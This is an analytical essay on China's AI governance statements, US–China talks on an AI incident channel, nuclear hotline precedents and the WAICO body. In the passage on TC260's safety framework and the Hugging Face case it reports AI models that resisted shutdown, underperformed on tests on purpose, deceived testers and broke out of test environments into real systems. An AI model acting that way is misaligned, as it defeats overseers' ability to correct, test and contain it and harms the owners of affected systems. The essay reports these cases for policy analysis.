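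The Shanghai speech also contained the most concrete offers. Over five years, China would provide 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for people from developing countries. It would also set up AI application centres with six groups of states, including the African Union and the Arab League, and let 30 countries use a Chinese AI system that warns of dangerous weather. These offers are useful but small. The training amounts to 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world, and Xi did not commit a sum of money to any of the promises. By contrast, the State Council's white paper records that China invested 1.5 billion yuan in a biodiversity fund. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) describes the white paper as a balancing act between global ambitions and financial restraint, a description that also fits the Shanghai offers.

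In September, a researcher who had left Anthropic said that people who build advanced AI seriously believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that progress "should be slower". On 14 September, the Chinese foreign ministry replied to a different American argument, that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger US national security, and objected to "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework Amid Rising Concerns* (2026) reports both the warnings and the reply.

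The next day a journalist asked Guo Jiakun, the ministry's spokesperson, about the calls to slow down. Guo said AI's rapid development made it all the more important to strengthen safeguards promptly so that AI does not get out of control. He referred to new Chinese safety guidelines, published the day before, and said China stood ready to work with all countries through the UN. In Xinhua's account, he neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown.

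Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, spoke to the Security Council on 23 September at a meeting on AI and international security. Fu asked countries to improve emergency response and cross-border cooperation, to avoid strategic misjudgment and an arms race in military AI, and to ensure that people always make the final decision. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), Fu also argued that exclusive "small circles" are a security problem because they split technical standards and leave systems incompatible. He invited countries to join WAICO. The argument about small circles has some merit, because two countries whose engineers use different tests and reporting formats would find it harder to deal with a runaway agent together. But it supports common safety standards much better than it supports free trade in chips.

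Xi made the last and narrowest of these statements when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more "to guard against safety risks" of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The remark is one sentence in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), between a passage on drugs and fraud and one on Taiwan.

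### Five recurring demands

The statements share five demands, but they do not all appear every time.

| Statement | UN in the lead | Human control | Access for developing countries | Open technology | No blocs or barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Yes | "Controllability" | Yes | Yes | Barriers only |
| Xi in Gyeongju, November 2025 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
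| White paper, June 2026 | Yes | For weapons | Yes | In general terms | Yes |
| Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guo Jiakun, 15 September 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fu Cong, 23 September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Xi to Trump, 19 November 2026 | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Xinhua's accounts of the last three are summaries, so a "No" there is weaker evidence than a "No" for a full text. Xi made all five demands before an international audience in Shanghai. But in the part of the Shenzhen conversation that China chose to publish, he raised only human control with Trump, the one leader who could relax the American chip restrictions. Beijing may see loss of control as an issue for the two leading AI powers and access as an issue for everyone else. Or Chinese diplomats may have picked the item that Trump was most likely to accept.

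China prefers the UN because each of the 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly, most members are developing countries, and the United States has no veto there. China also has a veto in the Security Council, which can impose binding measures. But China's approach to institutions has changed. In 2023 it supported talks within the UN framework about an international AI institution, and by 2026 it had founded one itself.

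The demand for open-weight models is hard to reconcile with the demand for AI that people can always control, because developers cannot recall open-weight models after release. The safety guidelines that Guo mentioned, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), warn that users can remove or weaken the safeguards of open models and that developers cannot repair every copy. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, also lists drawbacks of closed models, such as safety rules that outsiders cannot easily check. Chinese companies defend openness by arguing that cybersecurity teams can inspect open-weight models, modify them and use them for defence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

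Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, thinks Chinese companies may find it harder to keep their models open, because frontier models are expensive to train and become riskier to release as they improve. Schaefer wrote for DigiChina that Xi's Shanghai speech suggested China was not ready to give up open source yet.

### No inspectors, training limits or pause

None of the AI proposals in these statements includes international inspection. China has not proposed a limit on the compute used to train a model, a pause in frontier development, or penalties for countries that break their promises. The Initiative calls for AI technology that people can review, monitor and trace, but it does not suggest that foreigners should review it. The white paper calls for preventing an arms race but gives no numbers.

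Of the five jobs for an international body, China has asked for warning and common standards, and it supports the UN's work on assessment. It has not asked for inspection or enforcement. China is not alone in avoiding these subjects, since Trump opposes global rules altogether.

China also has its own reasons to avoid binding international controls on AI. It is still behind, and a joint pause would preserve that gap. Inspectors would need access to data centres, where China's security services worry about foreign spying. Since 2023 China has also demanded consensus and respect for national differences, which are hard to reconcile with a body that can overrule a government.

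Technology columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) argues in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that the United States and China should slow the race and give companies and researchers direct channels for sharing safety information. China's Action Plan makes a milder version of the second proposal by encouraging AI companies in different countries to cooperate on safety. Chinese leaders have not taken up the proposal to slow the race.

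### Chips, influence and standards

Sceptics have three explanations of China's requests that do not depend on any fear of AI.

One explanation for these calls is that Beijing wants relief from American chip controls. It has demanded the removal of barriers since its first statement, including in material for a domestic audience. TC260's framework lists export controls among AI security risks because a country could cut off China's supply of chips, software and services. This is good evidence that Beijing wants the controls lifted, which it has said openly, but much weaker evidence that its talk of danger is only a cover for that aim. American officials justify the controls by pointing to the dangers of advanced AI, so a government that cared only about chips would do better to play those dangers down. Xi's warnings about loss of control make it slightly harder to argue that every country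 should have unrestricted access to the technology.

Another explanation is that China wants influence in the Global South, a loose term for developing countries. Almost everything China has offered goes to them. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) describes Xi's Shanghai speech as AI diplomacy to challenge American dominance. Schaefer expects WAICO to steer developing countries towards Chinese chips, models and software, and sees the popularity of China's open models as a rare chance to make other countries dependent on them. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, argues that Xi's language about cultural diversity is not meant for officials in Washington, who may dismiss it. Governments that have no frontier AI company and fear exclusion from the AI economy have good reason to listen.

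The same writers doubt that the strategy will work as well as Beijing hopes. Schaefer notes that China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance bodies have not been very successful, and wants to see a broader range of countries sign up. Costigan tests China's promise to respect every culture's AI against the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model from Taiwanese government data, the languages of its ethnic minorities and traditional Chinese characters, partly to avoid dependence on Chinese models. It is hard to imagine Beijing supporting that. These are fair objections to the offer, but they don't show that China is indifferent to AI risks, since a country can seek influence by supplying something that other countries need.

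The remaining explanation is that China wants to write the rules. Xi's formula in Gyeongju about development strategies, governance rules and technical standards also appears in his Shanghai speech, Fu's remarks to the Security Council and TC260's framework. Standards give a commercial head start to companies whose products already meet them. ANSI sees the Action Plan as a sign of China's ambition to shape global AI governance in a period of intense technological competition. ANSI represents American interests in the same standards bodies, but its judgement seems right, and the ambition is explicit in the Chinese texts. China could also want the rules to be good, and any agreement with the United States on how to test AI agents would require someone to draft a standard.

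### How seriously China takes the danger

Documents written for Chinese officials and companies are better evidence of concern than speeches to foreigners. The most detailed is Framework 3.0, which TC260 published on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It comes with an English translation, so it was partly meant for foreign readers, but its main users are Chinese developers and regulators.

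In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems, so progress accelerates. It says people need to watch whether the speed and direction of progress go beyond what they can predict and control. The framework warns that models may acquire system privileges and outside resources without permission, deceive their testers, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that deliberately did badly when they recognised a test, and models that escaped a test environment and broke into real systems to get a better score. The last example matches what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July. TC260 also calls for research into agreed guidelines for catastrophic AI risks.

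This wording is close to that of Western AI safety research. Sheehan and Singer noticed growing concern in the framework's previous edition, which also kept the Communist Party's focus on information content. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, saw a "major leap" in the framework's logic after its first edition. China Daily reported that Wang believes the core aim has moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control, and that the stakes include humanity's long-term survival.

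But the framework also calls promoting innovation the first priority, and nobody has to follow it. Wen Yuheng, a specialist in AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls it a benchmark that regulators may use when they supervise companies. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen argues that safeguards should become stricter as developers discover higher risks, and that unsafe innovation could become a destructive force. Tightening safeguards this way is reasonable for products whose faults show up gradually, but it would work less well for a system that hides its abilities during tests, one of the dangers TC260 describes.

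State television also asked Wen about American claims that a Chinese lead in AI would threaten US national security. Wen called the claims one-sided and said a Chinese lead would not necessarily be a threat, because China puts people first and gives equal weight to safety and development. He recommended that the major powers trust each other and learn from each other's rules, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), which reprinted the interview. His advice to learn from each other's rules is practical, but his reassurance about national security is less convincing because a Chinese minister had just described AI as a strategic battleground among major powers.

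That minister was Chen Yixin, who runs the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. In an article for a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration, Chen called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, with a supervision platform to monitor dangers and give early warning. Most of the dangers Chen listed come from human enemies. Chen wrote that hostile forces use AI to spread political rumours, a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security". Foreign spies use it to collect secrets, Chen added, and attackers use it to find weaknesses in computer systems. Chen also complained that Chinese users leak sensitive data by feeding it to foreign AI products. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) does not mention Chen worrying that AI itself might escape control.

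Chen's article is compatible with TC260's framework, since a security minister and a committee of technical experts naturally worry about different things. But it is a reason not to read every Chinese call for "control" as a call for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Arcesati points out that "controllable" has long been a stock word in Chinese AI policy, and that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports that Chinese literature has no established definition of "loss of control" for AI. The glossary separates cases where a system no longer works according to set rules or human wishes, which could include a hallucinating chatbot, from cases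 where people can no longer direct the system, which would not.

Just before the Shenzhen summit, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals conflict with what people expect of it, and that humanity might not survive. According to the LessWrong essay *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan considers this the strongest warning of its kind in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the article may express only the journal's own view, and it does not call for a slowdown. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. That belief would give them little reason to stop building it.

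Chinese laboratories are still working on self-improving AI. Four days after TC260 warned about it, CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) described a report by researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies on how to achieve it, with a title that begins "The Last AI Built by Humans". The AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, whose impression is that Chinese AI companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Official worry has not yet held anyone back, but this does not show that China is uniquely reckless, since American laboratories are pursuing self-improvement too.

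Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, offers the most persuasive account of the change. When Chinese models were far behind, officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and regulate only their applications. As the models approach the frontier, their safety becomes a problem for China itself, and China also needs to show that it takes the problem seriously if it wants to lead. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. On this account, sincere concern and self-interest grow together and should keep growing as Chinese AI improves. The evidence fits this account better than the view that the warnings are purely for show. American negotiators therefore have reason to expect Chinese interest in alerts and in tests for AI agents, but no reason yet to expect China to accept a pause.

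A domestic step that required China to give something up would be better evidence than another speech. For example, China could make safety tests compulsory for frontier models and block the release of any open-weight model that failed them. Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. Even then, the motive might be unclear. Media reported in the summer of 2026 that Beijing might restrict access to Chinese open models, and Arcesati could not tell whether Beijing feared the models themselves or feared losing valuable know-how to foreigners.

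## US–China talks and the AI incident channel

American officials have proposed discussing alerts and safety tests, which are also the subjects on which China seems most willing to negotiate. By the end of September 2026, the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue and open an incident channel. They had not said publicly which incidents the channel would cover, who would answer it, or what either side must do after an alert. American and Soviet negotiators faced the same questions about nuclear weapons.

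### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and the delegations issued no joint statement. They held no second round before President Joe Biden left office.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, the groundwork took five years of "Track II" talks, in which scholars and former officials meet without speaking for their governments. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, convened the talks with the security centre at Tsinghua University.

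The leaders gave up little by agreeing to the sentence, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine decide to launch, and neither can check whether the other complies. The sentence is also narrow. If a president launched because an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, that would still comply, because a human made the decision.

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity", because Washington promoted it afterwards as a set of deals and Beijing as a doctrine.

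Specialists differed on what the visit meant for AI. Fudan University (2026) published the view that the visit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the promise of the newly announced channels as uncertain. The visit's most practical result was an invitation for Xi to come to Washington in the autumn, which gave officials a deadline. In July, Reuters reported that the two governments were planning an official dialogue on AI. Asia Times (2026) expected frontier-model risks and intellectual property protection to top the Washington agenda.

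### The September agreement

On Sunday 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House, Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. He made the proposal to China's vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan's New York headquarters. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented the arrangement as a means of communication and nothing like a treaty. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls were not part of the talks. Beijing did not say at first whether it accepted the proposal.

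Earlier that month, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei had reported that Washington also wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. This information sharing could be as useful as the government channel, because engineers at the laboratories are likely to notice problems before officials do.

Economic officials held the talks. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). These consultations were in their eighth round, so the negotiators knew one another and had a reason to keep meeting. But a trade ministry does not normally monitor computer networks at night or judge whether a strange event is an attack. If the channel stays with the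 people who negotiated it, they will need a fast way to reach the security agencies that do this work.

The leaders approved the idea during Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, and it reports no major breakthroughs. Each government then published its own version of the AI agreement, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

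| Point | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", while Beijing kept using "AI", but both terms refer here to AI in general. The two versions match closely enough to show a real agreement. The agreement's biggest gap is that neither version defines an incident.

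The governments disagree more seriously about what the dialogue is for. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) also quotes him rejecting "a globalist scheme of control". On 28 September a journalist asked Guo Jiakun whether the dialogue would be sufficient for governing AI worldwide. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Guo answered that the UN should be the main channel and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States as well. He also placed the talks within a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", whereas the White House's wording in May had left out "respect".

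Kratsios therefore wants the dialogue instead of global rules, while Guo wants both. They can still operate a hotline despite this disagreement. The disagreement would matter if American and Chinese officials wrote a good definition of an incident and Beijing then proposed it at the UN for every country to adopt.

### November and the meeting in Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech that the Treasury released on 10 November, six weeks after the summit. Besides the exchanges on model testing and human judgement, he expected the two sides to establish a direct channel for either to promptly report serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

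China's public summary of the dialogue did not list these subjects. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted this on 17 November, when the governments had not announced a date for the next round. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may have discussed AI there. But the public record does not show that a November round took place.

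In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that AI regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026), while Xi asked for coordination and human control. Bloomberg reported that Trump told foreign leaders AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also said, "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

Trump's rejection of global rules is consistent with his acceptance of talks with Xi. Global rules could limit what American companies build. An incident channel does not stop them from training or selling models, it gives no third country a vote, and Trump can abandon it whenever he likes. He has accepted cooperation that puts the United States at almost no disadvantage in the race with China, so his support for the channel is poor evidence that he would accept limits on development.

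The claim that the Shenzhen meeting produced "minimum guardrails" for AI goes further than the Chinese readout. Xi's appeal is the only mention of AI in Xinhua's account, which reports no guardrails, incident channel, round of the dialogue or remark by Trump on the subject. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, which could later include AI. The leaders may still have agreed on something about AI, since the readout also omits the channel they had approved in September. But without an American text that confirms it, the claim is unsupported.

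### How an alert would work

An alert passes through five stages, and it can fail at any of them.

The process begins when someone detects an incident. An engineer at an AI company might notice that an agent has left its test environment, or a victim might see intruders in its network. Neither works for the government, so officials depend on someone reporting the incident to them.

An official then has to decide, usually with incomplete facts, whether the incident meets the threshold for reporting it abroad. Lawyers may worry about liability, and intelligence officers about revealing secrets. If only the president can approve a message, the report of an overnight accident may be delayed until morning.

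The message has to be short enough to write quickly and specific enough to act on. A useful one would give the time of the incident, the systems affected and the network addresses the agent is using. It would also state whether the agent is still active and whether anyone in government ordered the operation. It would not need to explain how the model was built.

The receiving government then has to confirm that the message came from the other government. Criminals already use AI-generated voices to impersonate American officials, so a familiar voice on the phone is no longer good evidence. Officials can exchange secret codes in advance and send test messages regularly. Without such precautions, an attacker could pose as the US government and tell Chinese officials to ignore an intrusion, claiming it was an accident.

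The last stage is the response, in which the receiving government acknowledges the message, warns the owners of the affected systems and blocks the agent. It may also ask questions, and should not retaliate while it waits for answers. A second message can then explain the cause, and a third can confirm that the incident is over.

EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do afterwards. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States and China lack shared criteria for when to notify each other and a common understanding of how to respond. One of them could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack.

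Bessent has described the reporting threshold in two ways. In September he referred to incidents that affect national security, and in November to "serious" incidents involving a country's own models. If an American AI agent disabled a Chinese hospital's records, the incident might be serious without threatening national security. It is also unclear which models count as a country's own. If a criminal in Europe used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American bank, Beijing might not know about the attack and could reasonably say that it was not responsible for reporting it.

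A harder case is an American military error in the spring of 2026, when an analyst used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intelligence about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air and troops were preparing to board when a closer review exposed the mistake. A source told the American broadcaster CNN that the false report "almost started a war". *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) recounts the incident in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the story, but the facts come from CNN.

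A channel for runaway agents might not cover the case, because no AI escaped and nobody attacked a network. Yet few recorded AI errors have come closer to causing an armed clash between the two countries. If troops had boarded the ship, Beijing would have needed an explanation within minutes. A sensible definition would therefore cover any AI error that could lead one country's forces to act against the other. It would leave out errors that people catch before any forces act, because few militaries would agree to report them all.

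The duty to answer also deserves more attention. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but China has left American calls unanswered in several crises. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel could fail in the same way if Chinese officers had to wait for political approval before answering.

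### What nuclear negotiators wrote down

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders could take many hours to arrive. In June 1963 their governments agreed to build a direct link, using teleprinters instead of telephones because written messages were easier to translate accurately. Each government had to keep the link working and deliver messages promptly to its leader, but neither had to send messages or reply to them.

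The hotline was still useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American naval ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War. President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell the Soviet leadership that American aircraft were flying towards the area only to investigate. Each side could see the other's movements but had to guess the reason for them. An AI channel would have much the same purpose, letting each government explain actions that the other could see.

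The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and their 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war added a list of incidents that each had to report to the other. Each had to give immediate notice of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, and the weapon's owner had to try to make it harmless. Both also had to report unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of war. They used the hotline for urgent messages.

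The word "unexplained" was well chosen because it meant that neither government could wait for a finished investigation. It would also suit AI, since engineers may stop an agent long before they understand why it acted as it did. The duty to make the weapon harmless would become a duty to shut down the agent. That could be harder, because a government knows where its nuclear weapons are, but an AI agent may have copied itself to computers that nobody has identified.

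The Soviet government's delay in disclosing the Chernobyl accident led to the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, but the government made no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Governments adopted the convention five months later. It covers accidents that release, or are likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's radiological safety. The government concerned must notify affected states and the IAEA at once, keep a contact point available at all times, and respond promptly to affected states' questions.

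| Agreement | What triggers a message | Who receives it | Duty after the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 hotline | Left to each leader | Staff at a permanent terminal | Deliver it promptly to the leader |
| 1971 accidents agreement | Listed nuclear incidents and warnings | The other government, by hotline if urgent | Owner tries to make the weapon harmless |
| 1986 convention | A radioactive release that could matter across a border | Affected states and the IAEA | Send updates and answer questions promptly |
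| 2026 AI channel | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents" | Not public | Not public |

As published, the 2026 agreement most resembles the 1963 agreement. It establishes that the governments want to be able to talk and leaves the rest to their judgement. The 1986 convention is the best model for completing the 2026 agreement, because it addresses all three gaps and requires no inspectors. Its test of cross-border harm would also suit AI better than a list of forbidden technologies, which engineers would soon make obsolete.

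The nuclear comparison has limits. Other countries can eventually detect radiation from a large accident, as Sweden did, but an AI agent may leave traces that look like an ordinary hacker's. The 1986 convention also makes reporting nuclear weapons accidents voluntary. Washington and Beijing would probably want the same exception for their military AI, which would exempt some of the incidents most likely to start a war from mandatory reporting.

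### The Hugging Face break-in as a test case

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, before the incident channel existed, but the case is useful for working out what such a channel would have required.

OpenAI's first duty would have been to tell Hugging Face, whose engineers could fix the vulnerabilities, and its second to tell the US government. Since both companies are American, US officials might have seen no reason to tell anyone else. But developers around the world, including Chinese ones, publish and download models through Hugging Face. Until investigators could rule out that the agents had altered those files, the break-in might have affected people in other countries.

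A test like that of the 1986 convention would have required Washington to send Beijing a brief notice, because harm abroad was possible. Under Bessent's September wording, Washington could have kept quiet on the ground that no Chinese national security interest was at stake. China would then have learned about one of the most important AI accidents of the year from the news.

Now suppose that the platform had been Chinese, so that Beijing had to decide whether it was under American attack. A workable schedule might have looked like this:

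| Time after detection | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Within minutes | OpenAI | Stops the agents and preserves the records |
| Within an hour | OpenAI | Tells the US government which foreign systems are affected |
| Within two hours | Washington | Tells Beijing that the intrusion is unintended and which addresses to block |
| On receipt | Beijing | Authenticates the message, acknowledges it and warns the platform |
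| Within a day | Washington | Reports whether any agents are still active |
| Within weeks | Both governments | Exchange a short account of the cause |

The hours are illustrative, but the order matters. Washington should send its first message before anyone has explained the agents' behaviour, because Beijing would not wait for an explanation before deciding how to respond. Some experts think there may be even less time. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes proposals for a hotline for autonomous AI, combined with human control over any cyberattack with serious consequences. Human control would help if an alert came late, because a person could question a retaliatory strike before a machine carried it out.

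The Chinese platform might also have noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Beijing would then need the right to ask whether the intrusion came from the United States, and Washington would need to answer quickly, even if only to say that it did not know. A channel that each government used only to report incidents caused by its own side would be useless in that situation.

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records about individuals, according to EconoTimes. As an American ally, Australia could expect a sympathetic hearing in Washington, but the US–China channel would not have helped it. If an American or Chinese model got into a government system in Brazil or Kenya, officials there would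 have no such channel to Washington or Beijing.

### Why a government might stay silent

A government that reports an AI accident admits that one of its companies lost control of a powerful system. The admission may lead to lawsuits, stricter laws and embarrassment abroad. It also gives the rival useful information. If Washington reported that an American agent had broken into a well-defended network, Beijing would learn what American models can do, and perhaps how to make a Chinese model do the same. The reporting government might also fear that its rival would disbelieve the report or use it to justify sanctions.

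A government that weighs the expected harm of reporting an accidental intrusion against that of staying silent will report only if its rival is likely enough to discover the intrusion. Suppose that a mistaken retaliation would do the government 100 units of harm and that making a report would do it 10. If it stays silent, there is a 15% chance that the rival finds the intrusion and retaliates, so the expected harm is 15. If a report lowers that chance to 1%, the expected harm of reporting is 10 + 1 = 11, and the government should report. But if the chance of retaliation without a report is only 5%, the expected harm of silence is 5, compared with 11 for reporting, and the government should stay silent.

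Making a report less harmful to the government that files it changes the result. If a report does 3 units of harm instead of 10, the average loss from reporting is 4, and the government has a reason to report even the incident that its rival would probably have missed. The most direct way to reduce the harm is to agree that a notice is not an admission of fault and that neither side will publish it without the other's consent. A fixed form would help too, because officials could send the time, the affected systems and the addresses to block without debating which secrets to reveal. Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested starting cooperation with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could hinder even that.

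American aviation offers another precedent. Since the 1970s, pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not punish them. The aviation regulator also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports promptly. Companies that run frontier models could have similar protection when they report accidents quickly. The protection should not cover a company that hid an accident or ignored earlier warnings, because that would reward carelessness.

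Easy reporting might also tempt states to lie. A state that had attacked its rival on purpose could send a notice calling the attack an accident. The receiving government should therefore judge a notice by what it can check, such as whether the listed addresses are correct and whether the intrusion stops when the sender says it will. Sending a false notice would be risky, because the rival would be less likely to believe the next one, even if it reported a real accident.

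The channel will also work better if officials use it before a crisis. If they use it only in emergencies, any call will be frightening in itself, and the person who answers may never have spoken to the caller. They could send a test message every day, as well as notices of minor incidents and of large cybersecurity exercises that might look like attacks. American and Soviet operators tested their hotline every hour.

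## The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai

Brazil and Kenya both belong to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its founding agreement mentions AI risks, but mostly describes work on giving developing countries access to AI and aligning technical standards. The two countries would receive no information through an incident channel between Washington and Beijing, and WAICO membership alone would not bring them a warning about a runaway AI agent.

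### From proposal to ratification

When Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, Chinese officials said the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI and called the new body a "useful supplement" to it, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025*. The plans included training, research partnerships and sharing open-source models, as Outlook Business reported in *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. On 17 June 2026, after Xi had promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that China was accelerating preparations.

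Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. No country had formally announced its membership before then, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). Pakistan and Laos sent their foreign ministers, Kazakhstan its AI minister, and Russia a deputy chief of staff from the presidential office (China's Foreign Ministry, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026).

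Eight more countries signed two weeks later. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam the next day, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November, China counted 38 founding members, but its spokesperson did not name the newest.

The agreement enters into force only when three states have ratified it. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November. Three days later, Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to ratify, so the agreement still needed two more states at that point.

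WAICO had probably not begun regular work by early December. In August it was still settling its leadership, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. In November Guo still spoke of *choujian* (筹建), preparing and setting up an organisation, and promised to bring WAICO into operation. In Xinhua's account, Guo named no head, budget or first project.

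### Organs, votes and money

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, describes the agreement article by article. The agreement sets four aims: to develop AI that serves people and is available to all, to cooperate in an open and fair environment, to narrow the gap between countries with AI and those without it, and to address AI's risks together. The organisation may deal only with civilian AI, so it cannot address the military errors that could most easily start a war.

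WAICO's two organs are a Council of member states, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council considers geographical balance when electing a chairperson, but the agreement does not define the chairperson's powers. According to SESEC, the Council can also set up working groups and admit non-members as observers. The United States could therefore attend without joining if the Council agreed.

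The Council needs two-thirds of all members for a quorum and tries to decide by consensus. If every effort at consensus fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can make the decision. This is more flexible than the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, in which China wanted countries to act by consensus.

| Number of members | Needed for a quorum | Fewest votes that can carry a decision, if nobody abstains |
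|---|---|---|
| 3 (the minimum for entry into force) | 2 | 2 |
| 29 (the original signatories) | 20 | 14 |
| 38 (the founding members in November) | 26 | 18 |

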